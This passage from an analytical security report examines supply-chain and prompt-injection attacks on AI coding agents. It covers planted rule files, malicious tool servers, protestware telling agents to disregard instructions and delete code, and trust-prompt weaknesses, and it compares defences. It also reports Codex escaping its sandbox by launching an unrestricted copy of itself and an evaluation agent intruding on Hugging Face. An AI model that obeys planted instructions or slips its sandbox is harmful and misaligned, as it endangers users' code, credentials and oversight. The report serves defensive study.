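On one view, every case here is a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they already trust, and coding agents are just a new target. The break-ins at AWS and Nx exploited build systems that gave strangers' pull requests too many privileges, a mistake unrelated to language models. The postmark-mcp publisher copied a real project and added one line. Most of the payloads would have worked even if coding agents did not exist.

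Miasma supports this view, even though it is known as an attack on agents. SafeDep counts seven kinds of settings file in the campaign, five from the mantine-datatable project and two from other repositories. Four of the seven belong to VS Code and the package managers npm, Composer and Bundler, and they run their commands without any agent. The credential stealer they launched came in a wrapper that SafeDep keeps finding in unrelated malware.

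If the view is right, existing defences should work against these attacks too, and against malicious code they partly do. By Socket's own figures, reported by Notebookcheck, its median time to detect the TrapDoor packages was five minutes and 27 seconds. Detected packages must still be removed, however. A user reported the Nx malware within two hours, but npm took more than four to remove the main package.

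The supply-chain view explains how most attackers got in, but it explains less well what the Downloads file and hackerbot-claw's CLAUDE.md were meant to do. Neither file contained a malicious program, and neither would have done anything without a model to read it.

### Text that works like code

Others think the important change is that text can now do what only programs could do before. Forever Security argues this from the history of downloads. Web pages have long been able to save files to a user's computer, which used to be dangerous because a downloaded program could run itself. Operating systems closed that gap by asking for approval before running such a program, but the approval doesn't cover a text file that an agent will obey.

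Forever Security also argues that defences designed around a person fail when an agent takes that person's place. It reports that about a quarter of the agent sessions it monitors open a real browser, so a page could save a hostile file with nobody watching. David could not check that figure independently, and it doesn't cover how many of those agents, or their users, later started work in the Downloads folder.

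Review practices have not adapted to these attacks. SafeDep writes that almost nobody reviews settings files that run commands and that developers click through the trust prompts without reading them. As early as March 2025, Karliner recommended giving rule files the same scrutiny as executable code.

A settings file that runs a command is code in the ordinary sense, and a scanner can look for the command. In Miasma's case, the files that launched the malware were easier to find than the main program. GitHub's code search doesn't index files above about 384 KB, and the main program was far larger than that. The launch files were short enough to be searchable, and all seven kinds contained the same command.

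Scanners and reviewers are more likely to miss hostile instructions written in plain English than a planted command, because an attacker can word the instructions in many ways and surround them with sensible advice. However, the attacker can't count on a model to follow them.

### Agents that work as designed

Forever Security, which found the Downloads attack, does not blame the agents. It compares an agent that follows a hostile AGENTS.md to a browser that displays a phishing page, because both are working as designed. On this view, whoever trusts the folder is responsible. In March 2025, Cursor and GitHub had taken a similar position on hidden instructions. AWS added safeguards to its agents that summer, but also told customers to set their own controls under its "shared responsibility" model.

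Anthropic has defended the position in the most detail, in reply to two reports about tool servers. *TrustFall*, Utevsky's May 2026 analysis for the AI security company Adversa AI, showed that a project could define a tool server and approve it in the project's own settings. Claude Code then started the server as soon as the user trusted the folder. Anthropic declined the report because, in its view, a user who trusts a folder consents to the project's whole configuration.

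*Claude Code RCE Vulnerability* (2026), from the cybersecurity training company Immersive Labs, tested how far that consent extends. In its scenario, a maintainer trusts their own project. Months later, a stranger sends a pull request that adds a tool server with a familiar name. The maintainer switches to the stranger's version of the project to review it and opens Claude Code. The server's command runs before the maintainer types anything, even if they are not logged in.

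Anthropic replied that this was "working as designed". Trust in a folder covers whatever the user later brings into it, including other people's branches, and VS Code follows the same rule. Anthropic therefore considers a malicious pull request to a trusted project "outside the threat model of the trust prompt".

There is a good case for asking users once per folder whether to trust its files, which is at least easy to understand. An agent that ignored project files would be much less useful, and vendors can't tell remotely whether a company's set-up command is legitimate. More prompts might not help, since users already approve nearly all of the ones they see.

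People usually open someone else's pull request to decide whether to accept it. Immersive Labs points out that trusting a repository doesn't mean trusting every branch submitted to it. Anthropic's reply shows that the behaviour is intentional and matches VS Code's, but not that a maintainer who accepted the trust prompt months earlier understood it that way.

Utevsky accepts Anthropic's right to set the boundary, but objects that users can't give informed consent. Before version 2.1, Claude Code's trust prompt warned that a project's tool servers could run code, and let the user trust the folder with those servers disabled. The newer prompt has neither the warning nor that option. It refers to reading, editing and executing files "here", although a tool server can read files anywhere the user can.

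The wording of the prompt varies by vendor. In Utevsky's comparison, Gemini CLI listed each tool server by name, Cursor's command-line agent gave a general warning about them, and Claude Code and GitHub Copilot's command-line agent did not mention them. All four programs preselected the answer that trusts the folder, so the user only had to press Enter to accept it.

Vaughan (2026), in *The TrustFall Vulnerability*, writes that OpenAI's Codex is not affected and notes that it is absent from Utevsky's list. Its absence is weak evidence, because Utevsky mentions testing only the four programs on the list. Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* found that Codex has the related problem Immersive Labs described in Claude Code. Once the user has trusted a project, Codex loads later changes to its configuration without asking again.

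AWS and Anthropic reached different conclusions about very similar behaviour. In a June 2026 bulletin, AWS treated Amazon Q's automatic running of commands from project files as a security flaw, even though the user had to trust the project first. AWS fixed it by adding a separate approval for tool servers, which shows that behaviour described as "working as designed" can be a design choice that isn't technically necessary.

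The position is most convincing for a rule file that the user wrote or had a fair chance to read. It is much less convincing for Miasma and the Downloads file, which reached folders that users may already have trusted. It isn't reasonable to hold users responsible for files that appeared after they chose to trust a folder.

### Which defence would have stopped which case

Access tokens with narrower permissions would have prevented the most damage. With a read-only token, the Amazon Q intruder could not have changed the code. The same limit on Nx's automated job would have kept the attacker from starting the publishing workflow. Read-only access might also have protected Trivy, although the order of events there is unsettled. Miasma's operators would have been able to alter fewer projects if each stolen token had covered only one repository.

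The Claude Code extension is an exception, because the key that leaked from Fireworks was already read-only but gave access to data containing working credentials. Removing secrets from stored agent sessions would have helped more than narrowing the key's permissions. Narrower tokens also don't protect against a publisher who turns out to be hostile, as with postmark-mcp, or against a rule file in a Downloads folder.

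**Delayed updates** give scanners and other users time to find a bad release. VS Code now waits two hours before automatically installing a new version of an extension, according to The Hacker News' *Visual Studio Code*. With that delay, automatic updates would still have delivered the tampered Amazon Q release for about 29 and a half hours. A one-day delay would have outlasted the Nx malware and the altered Claude Code extension, but the delay would have had to be nearly a day and a half for Amazon Q and more than a week for postmark-mcp.

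These comparisons assume that somebody finds the problem while users wait, and that the delay applies to the channel the attack came through. VS Code's new rule covers extensions but not npm packages. The Cursor attacker replaced copies already in the marketplace's cache, so a delay counted from the official release date might not have protected Cursor's users. Waiting also delays security fixes.

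**Warnings for hidden characters** apply to only one case in the table, TrapDoor. The other planted instructions whose wording is known were in plain text. GitHub's warning flagged TrapDoor's pull requests, but it could not help a developer whose computer already had a TrapDoor package writing rule files to disk.

**Asking again before trusting a folder** would have helped most against Miasma. Immersive Labs suggests that Claude Code store a fingerprint of every settings file that can run a command, and check the files against those fingerprints each time it starts. If a file had changed, Claude Code would stop treating the folder as trusted and show the user which file it was. Developers with an existing copy of mantine-datatable would then have seen that an update had added a command. Immersive Labs concedes that some users would click through these prompts as well.

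The same check would have missed the Downloads file unless it also covered rule files, which change so often in normal work that the extra prompts would soon become routine. The check would not help in an automated build either. Utevsky found that Claude Code shows no trust prompt when it runs in a build system, and that Anthropic's official tool for GitHub enables a project's tool servers automatically. Claude's refusal protected the project from a hostile CLAUDE.md in the hackerbot-claw case, but a refusal could not have stopped a hostile tool server in such a set-up, because the server starts before the model does anything.

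Companies can already use Claude Code's centrally managed settings, which a project can't override, to stop projects from approving their own tool servers. Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* quotes Adversa AI's view that few organisations set this up securely. Administrators can also restrict which servers can run at all. That restriction could have blocked postmark-mcp and the cryptocurrency servers, provided that nobody had already approved them, but it would not have blocked Miasma's Claude Code settings, which used a session-start command rather than a tool server.

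**Sandboxing** was tested in only one case, Forever Security's reproduction of the Downloads attack. Codex's sandbox held at first, but Codex then got around it by starting an unrestricted copy of itself. To be dependable, a sandbox has to be outside the agent's control and has to contain extensions and tool servers too. Extensions run with the editor's permissions, and the tool servers that Utevsky tested ran outside any sandbox.

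Running the whole project, including its editor and tools, in a separate virtual machine would have kept the Nx malware away from wallets and keys stored elsewhere on the computer, but the malware could still have stolen any GitHub token the developer had put in the virtual machine. A virtual machine would not have stopped postmark-mcp, which needed only the email access its users had deliberately given it.

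**Refusal by the model** stopped hackerbot-claw and limited what the Nx attack got from its victims' agents. It offered no protection against postmark-mcp, the altered Claude Code extension, the cryptocurrency servers or three of the four launch files in Miasma's change to durabletask. In the Downloads case, refusal was the most important defence, and it failed.

These results support the supply-chain view for most of the table, since the defence that would have prevented the most damage is not specific to AI. That view doesn't help with the agent in the Downloads folder, because better tokens and quicker removal from registries would not have stopped the agent from following the file it found there.

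### What the vendors have changed

Vendors have made many changes since 2025, mostly to individual features:

| Date | Company | Change | Limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 May 2025 | GitHub | Shows a warning on files with hidden text | Applies on GitHub's website, not in editors |
| 17 and 29 July 2025 | AWS | Amazon Q asks before running certain search and network commands | Depends on the user's answer |
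| 1 August 2025 | AWS | Its Kiro editor asks before actions that could let planted text run code through its settings | Only in the supervised mode |
| October 2025 | Anthropic | Claude Code waits for the trust prompt before starting a project's tool servers | Projects could still approve their own servers |
| January 2026 | Anthropic | A project's settings can no longer redirect Claude Code's traffic | An agent can still be talked into redirecting it |
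| March 2026 | Anthropic | A project's settings can no longer bypass the trust prompt | Covers one setting |
| June 2026 | Microsoft | VS Code delays automatic extension updates by two hours | Shorter than the known attacks lasted |
| June 2026 | AWS | Amazon Q asks before starting any tool server | Depends on the user's answer |
| October and November 2026 | Cursor | Rebuilt its marketplace and replaced its credentials | Followed the attack |

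Utevsky lists the three flaws that Anthropic fixed and argues that they share a cause. In each case, a project's own settings could weaken the protection against that project, and Anthropic fixed the specific setting that was reported. Utevsky recommends that Claude Code accept such settings only from outside the project. This would last longer than another patch, but teams that share tool servers through their repositories would have to approve those servers separately.

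Even after the January fix, a hostile CLAUDE.md could still get Claude Code to redirect its own traffic in Forever Security's tests that October, which shows the limits of correcting settings one at a time. Anthropic has also enlarged the attack surface. Cornelißen notes that in September 2026 Claude Code began reading AGENTS.md files when there is no CLAUDE.md, so a file written for Codex can now reach both agents.

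According to Mindgard, Codex already computes a fingerprint of each project's configuration, so OpenAI would only need to make Codex withdraw its trust when the fingerprint changes. This would protect against later changes to settings, but not against a malicious rule file that the agent follows.

Cursor made the broadest changes after an attack. It checked that every other extension in its marketplace was authentic, began scanning its code repositories for secrets, and cut off Fireworks' access to its data. Where service providers allowed it, Cursor also restricted the network locations from which its credentials work. This restriction addresses a weakness that a read-only key had left open, because a thief who copies a credential can't use it from outside those locations.

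The registries have mostly responded to these cases by removing what others reported. David found that by 26 October 2026, npm's entry for function-color held only a security placeholder, so no one can install the old malware under that name. The attacker could make the AGENTS.md work again by changing only the package name.

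## What the cases show about attackers' intent

Most of these attackers have never explained their motives, and those who did had reasons to present them favorably. Any account of what they wanted therefore depends largely on indirect evidence.

The payload is usually the best place to start when inferring intent, because the attacker had to decide what it would do. A program that checks whether stolen passwords still work probably belongs to someone who plans to use or sell them. Targets are also evidence of intent, since a package named after a cryptocurrency tool will mostly attract people who own cryptocurrency. The destination of stolen data shows who could have benefited from it. Frequent small changes to a payload suggest that the attacker was still finding out what worked. An attacker's statement can be evidence of a grievance that doesn't show in the code, but it is the easiest evidence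 to fake, especially after an attack has failed.

An attacker can also have several aims at once. Someone may test a method in order to steal with it later, or destroy files as a protest.

### The Amazon Q intruder's explanation

The intruder told 404 Media that the aim was to expose Amazon's AI "security theater", meaning precautions that look impressive but protect nobody. SC Media quotes the intruder as saying the wiper was "designed to be defective", as a warning and a test of whether Amazon would own up. The intruder also said the same access would have allowed much worse, such as installing a credential stealer.

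This explanation combines two claims, that the attack was a protest and that it was meant to be harmless. Some evidence from before the attack supports the first. About twelve hours before adding the destructive prompt, the intruder's account posted a long complaint that Amazon Q faked its results, and called for a boycott. Bargury copied part of the complaint to his blog, mbgsec (2025). He also notes there that the message on the commit containing the prompt included the words "Shut it down". Eight days later the account posted another complaint about coding agents, this time in Turkish.

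But the complaint Bargury quotes is about a product that doesn't work, not about security, so the intruder may have added the security theme later. McLaughlin writes in The Information that if the intruder wanted to see whether Amazon would own up, AWS failed the test. But by the time 404 Media's story appeared, AWS had replaced the tampered version and kept quiet for four days. The intruder could have seen that silence first and described it as a test afterwards.

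The claim of harmlessness is harder to judge. In its favour, the intruder used powerful access for only a single command, and relied on an agent that many users had not installed when ordinary code would have deleted files more reliably. But someone who wanted to embarrass an AI product by making it do the damage could also have chosen the agent, so the choice doesn't show that the intruder meant the command to fail.

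The prompt asked for real destruction. Its instruction to skip hidden folders is weak evidence of restraint, because AWS's command-line tool keeps its login details in a hidden folder, and deleting that folder would have cut the agent off from the cloud resources it was supposed to delete next. A protester who wanted a harmless demonstration could have made the extension display a message instead.

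The official vulnerability entry, reproduced in INCIBE's *CVE-2025-8217* (2025), confirms that the code ran and that a syntax error stopped its call to Amazon Q. It doesn't explain why the error was there, and a deliberate mistake can look the same as an accidental one. A working version that the intruder had held back, or a note about the defect written before the release, would be much better evidence of restraint, but neither has surfaced.

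Some evidence has also disappeared. In a later post on mbgsec, Bargury writes that GitHub no longer showed the intruder's account or its repositories, one of which he had looked at the day before. The intruder had created that repository on 13 June 2025, a month before the attack, and named it after CodeWhisperer, an earlier Amazon coding assistant. Its code tried to obtain access to an AWS account. This could have been preparation for the attack, but a developer learning to use AWS might write something similar.

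Last Week in AWS, Corey Quinn's newsletter, calls the intruder "not exactly a reliable narrator" and considers the stated intent irrelevant. That is right for AWS's customers, who were relying on the attacker's mistake whatever the intent. But intent still matters for predicting what such an attacker would do next. A grievance against Amazon Q is the best-supported motive, though someone with a grievance may also want to cause damage.

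### A maintainer's protest in jqwik

In May 2026 the maintainer of jqwik, a library for testing Java programs, added text against coding agents to his own package, and he has explained his reasons. According to *Protestware for coding agents* (2026), he wrote in November 2025 that generative AI is unethical and that a project is entitled to oppose it.

Version 1.10.0 of jqwik, released on 25 May, printed a line telling agents to disregard their earlier instructions and delete all jqwik tests and code. It then printed control codes that erase the line on a terminal. A person running the tests there would see nothing unusual, but the line remained in saved logs and in the raw output that an agent reads. The text reached agents through test output, so it needed no rule file, extension or tool server.

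A user noticed the line two days later, after an automatic update. Snyk's *Protestware by open source maintainer to hinder agentic coding* (2026) identifies the maintainer as Johannes Link and reports that Claude Code flagged the instruction on the first test run, refused it and traced it to the package. Someone also opened an issue on the project's page claiming that months of work had been destroyed, but no published analysis confirms this.

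Link called the message "openly communicated resistance". The source code was public, and the name of the function that printed the message made its purpose plain. But Snyk says Link did not mention the message in the release notes until after the backlash. *Protestware for coding agents*, published three days after the release, reports that the notes warned against using the new version with coding agents. Both accounts can be right if Link changed the notes within those three days.

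The user guide presents erasing the line as a courtesy to human readers. That may have been Link's reason, but it also hid the instruction from most of the people whose files were at risk, even though the instruction was openly visible in the source code.

It is less certain whether Link wanted any agent to delete files. He compared the line to swearing at someone, suggesting he meant it as an insult. In version 1.10.1, he replaced it with a request asking agents not to use the library and to ignore its test results, and he made the hiding optional. His protest evidently didn't depend on deletion, but an agent that followed the original line could have destroyed a user's work before the change.

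Maintainers had used their own packages for protest before. In 2022 one put infinite loops into the popular packages colors and faker, and another made node-ipc overwrite files on computers with Russian or Belarusian internet addresses. Other packages displayed anti-war messages. *Protestware for coding agents* considers jqwik the first such protest with text aimed at a program. It also notes that checks on the package's origin would have found nothing wrong, because the rightful maintainer had released jqwik in the normal way.

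### Theft in Nx and TrapDoor

Theft is the obvious explanation for the Nx malware, but it published the data it collected in the victims' own GitHub accounts, which is a strange place for a thief to put it. The attacker did not have to run a server that investigators could trace, but this also exposed the secrets to other thieves.

What happened after the Nx attack is weak evidence of the original attacker's plans, because other people could have made victims' private repositories public or broken into the company whose servers were later shut down. The malware tried to shut down the victim's computer whenever they opened a terminal. That drew attention to the infection and had no obvious value to a thief, so the attacker may have wanted to cause trouble as well as steal.

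TrapDoor is a clearer case of theft. It mainly targeted people likely to own cryptocurrency, and it tested whether stolen credentials worked, which a protest or demonstration would not require. The operator was careless with the stolen data. According to The Hacker News, the Rust packages contained the key used to encrypt stolen wallet files, so anyone who took a package apart could have decrypted the files.

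The operator also left a planning document on the website that served the malware. Noqta (2026) reports that it described a "Universal AI Agent Extraction Framework", which suggests that the operator's plan included extracting secrets through agents. Socket, quoted in TechNadu's *TrapDoor Supply Chain Attack Targets npm, PyPI, and Crates.io, Steals Credentials, Crypto*, warns against reading the document as a list of what the malware did, because the operator had only partly implemented the design.

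### Experiments, and whose intent counts

Socket thinks TrapDoor's pull requests were probably a test, while Noqta writes that the operator hoped a maintainer would merge one. These explanations could both be true, because a thief would need to know whether the method worked before relying on it.

TrapDoor's hidden instructions were meant to collect a developer's secrets and send them out, so the pull requests look like an experiment meant to aid theft. Someone who only wanted to measure how maintainers responded could have used harmless text. The researchers who registered unclaimed package names in August 2026, for example, published packages that only reported that they had run.

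The account hackerbot-claw presented its whole campaign as research. It also published a scoreboard of its results and, according to StepSecurity, asked for cryptocurrency donations. Cohen found that neither of its two wallets had received a payment.

Its behaviour towards awesome-go looks less like research. The first malicious pull request that evening showed that the project's build system would run a stranger's code. That was enough to prove the flaw, and a researcher could have stopped there and reported it. Eleven minutes later, a second pull request sent the project's access token to the attacker's server.

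Accounts of the campaign differ on how much a person directed the agent. Robinson calls it an "autonomous attack campaign". Datadog, whose code was among the targets, says more cautiously that the attacker "claimed to be an AI agent". Cohen concludes that a person chose the targets and strategy while a model wrote the payloads and submitted the pull requests. He also concludes that the autonomous persona was partly a cover story.

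Cohen's evidence for automation includes a gap of 11 seconds between copying a project and submitting the first change. The evidence that a person was involved includes ten manual starts, grouped into four working sessions, among the 69 recorded runs of the job that updated the account's profile. About half an hour after the Trivy token was stolen, someone also reduced the profile updates from every 30 minutes to every five hours, perhaps to attract less attention.

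Some of this evidence could support either view. Cohen cites the eleven-minute gap at awesome-go first as a sign of machine speed and later as evidence of a decision by the human operator. An agent could also have changed its own update schedule. The manual starts are better evidence of a person, but they concern the profile page, not the attacks.

When an agent carries out an attack, the instructions and resources its operator gave it are the best guide to intent. An operator who asks for stolen tokens intends theft, even if the model writes all the code. But if the operator asks only for a list of flaws and the agent decides to steal a token as proof, the attack goes further than the operator intended, though the operator may still be responsible for giving the agent too much freedom.

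An intrusion can happen without a hostile operator. The newsletter tl;dr sec summarises Hugging Face's timeline of a July 2026 intrusion by an agent that was running OpenAI's ExploitGym evaluation. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, reconstructed about 17,600 of the agent's actions. The purpose of an evaluation is to measure what a model can do, but an investigator who saw only those actions might infer that a criminal was behind them.

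The operator of hackerbot-claw probably planned to steal credentials and not just list flaws, though it is unclear what the operator hoped to do with the credentials. The web domain that later received stolen tokens had its security certificates three days before the first attack, and someone had registered a similar domain about four weeks before that attack.

### No settled motive for postmark-mcp

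Koi speculates about what the publisher of postmark-mcp wanted with other people's emails, but concedes that "We'll never really know". The backdoor copied every ordinary message rather than selecting those with passwords or invoices. That fits a broad search for secrets, but it also fits Semgrep's suggestion that there was a single target.

The publisher may also have added the line to blind-copy test emails to himself and then released it by mistake. But the line was still there two versions later, and he deleted the package without correcting it or warning its users, so theft is more likely than a mistake. The evidence doesn't show what kind of information he was after.

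### Attributions to groups and states

CrowdStrike's comparison of SANDWORM_MODE with known attackers is weak evidence of who ran the worm, because many attackers now steal developers' credentials and use them to reach more software. SecurityLab's *Атака, которая выглядит как обычная работа ИИ-агента* (2026) ("An attack that looks like the ordinary work of an AI agent") reports that nobody knows who ran it, but that the tactics match the general direction of attacks by TeamPCP, a criminal group also known as Altered Spider, and by attackers linked to North Korea. A shared server, an unusual piece of code or a reused key would be stronger evidence, and SecurityLab mentions none of these.

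TeamPCP has signed some of its work. *Checkmarx Attack Chain* (McCarthy, 2026) reproduces a text file that malware left behind with the words "hugs from TeamPCP". Anyone can write another group's name in a file, so a signature needs other evidence to support it. McCarthy's timeline provides some by linking the attacks through stolen credentials. In the March 2026 attack on Trivy, attackers stole credentials belonging to Checkmarx, a security company. Four days later, attackers hijacked Checkmarx's software on Open VSX and GitHub. This chain of attacks begins after the Trivy extension was altered in February, so it doesn't show that TeamPCP altered the extension.

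Clues about location are even weaker. Cohen notes that hackerbot-claw was active at hours that suit someone in the Americas, but has low confidence in this evidence because two operators or an irregular schedule could produce the same pattern. The Turkish post from the Amazon Q intruder's account shows at most that the writer knew Turkish or had the text translated. Nobody has publicly tied the criminal group blamed for one of the Fireworks breaches to the altered Claude Code extension.

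### Whether any planted text tried to spread itself

A planted instruction could in principle spread without malware. It would tell the agent to copy the instruction into other projects, where other agents would read it and do the same. None of the published analyses describes an instruction of this kind. Ordinary code, attackers' accounts and normal software updates did the spreading:

| Case | What the text asked the agent to do | How the text reached more places | What analysts have published |
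|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q | Delete files and cloud resources | Extension update | The full prompt |
| Nx | List files | Malicious package versions | Four prompts, from 11 of 19 versions |
| Trivy extension | Collect secrets and send them out | Two altered versions | Descriptions of both prompts |
| hackerbot-claw | Change a README and approve a pull request | Attacker's pull requests | A description of the instructions |
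| TrapDoor | Run a false security scan | Malicious packages and attacker's pull requests | A description of the hidden text |
| SANDWORM_MODE | Read secrets and pass them to a tool | The worm's code | A description of the instructions |
| Miasma | Run a planted program | The worm's code, with stolen tokens | A description of the Cursor rule |
| Downloads folder | Install a malicious package | Not known | A description of a file of about 2,000 words |
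| jqwik | Delete tests and code | Library update | The full message |

Miasma came closest to a self-spreading instruction. Its Cursor rule contained an instruction for the agent to run a program, and the worm used ordinary code and stolen credentials to copy the same files into other repositories. An agent that followed the rule could therefore have helped it spread without being told to copy it.

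In two other cases, the agent was told to write in places where other people would read it. The hackerbot-claw instructions told Claude to commit a change to a shared project, but the change was a line in the README, not a copy of the instructions. The longer Trivy prompt told agents to send data through email, Slack and code repositories. Cohen describes the data as credentials and other findings, and mentions no request to include the prompt.

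Developers could also have spread TrapDoor's rule files by accident, by committing them to shared projects, but no published account confirms that this happened.

The published analyses may have missed exceptions. McCarty did not examine eight of the 19 malicious Nx versions, and a summary of a long prompt can omit a sentence about copying. The available account also omits the contents of the 42 AGENTS.md files that JFrog reported. Those files would be especially useful to examine because someone had already placed them in repositories that other developers could copy.
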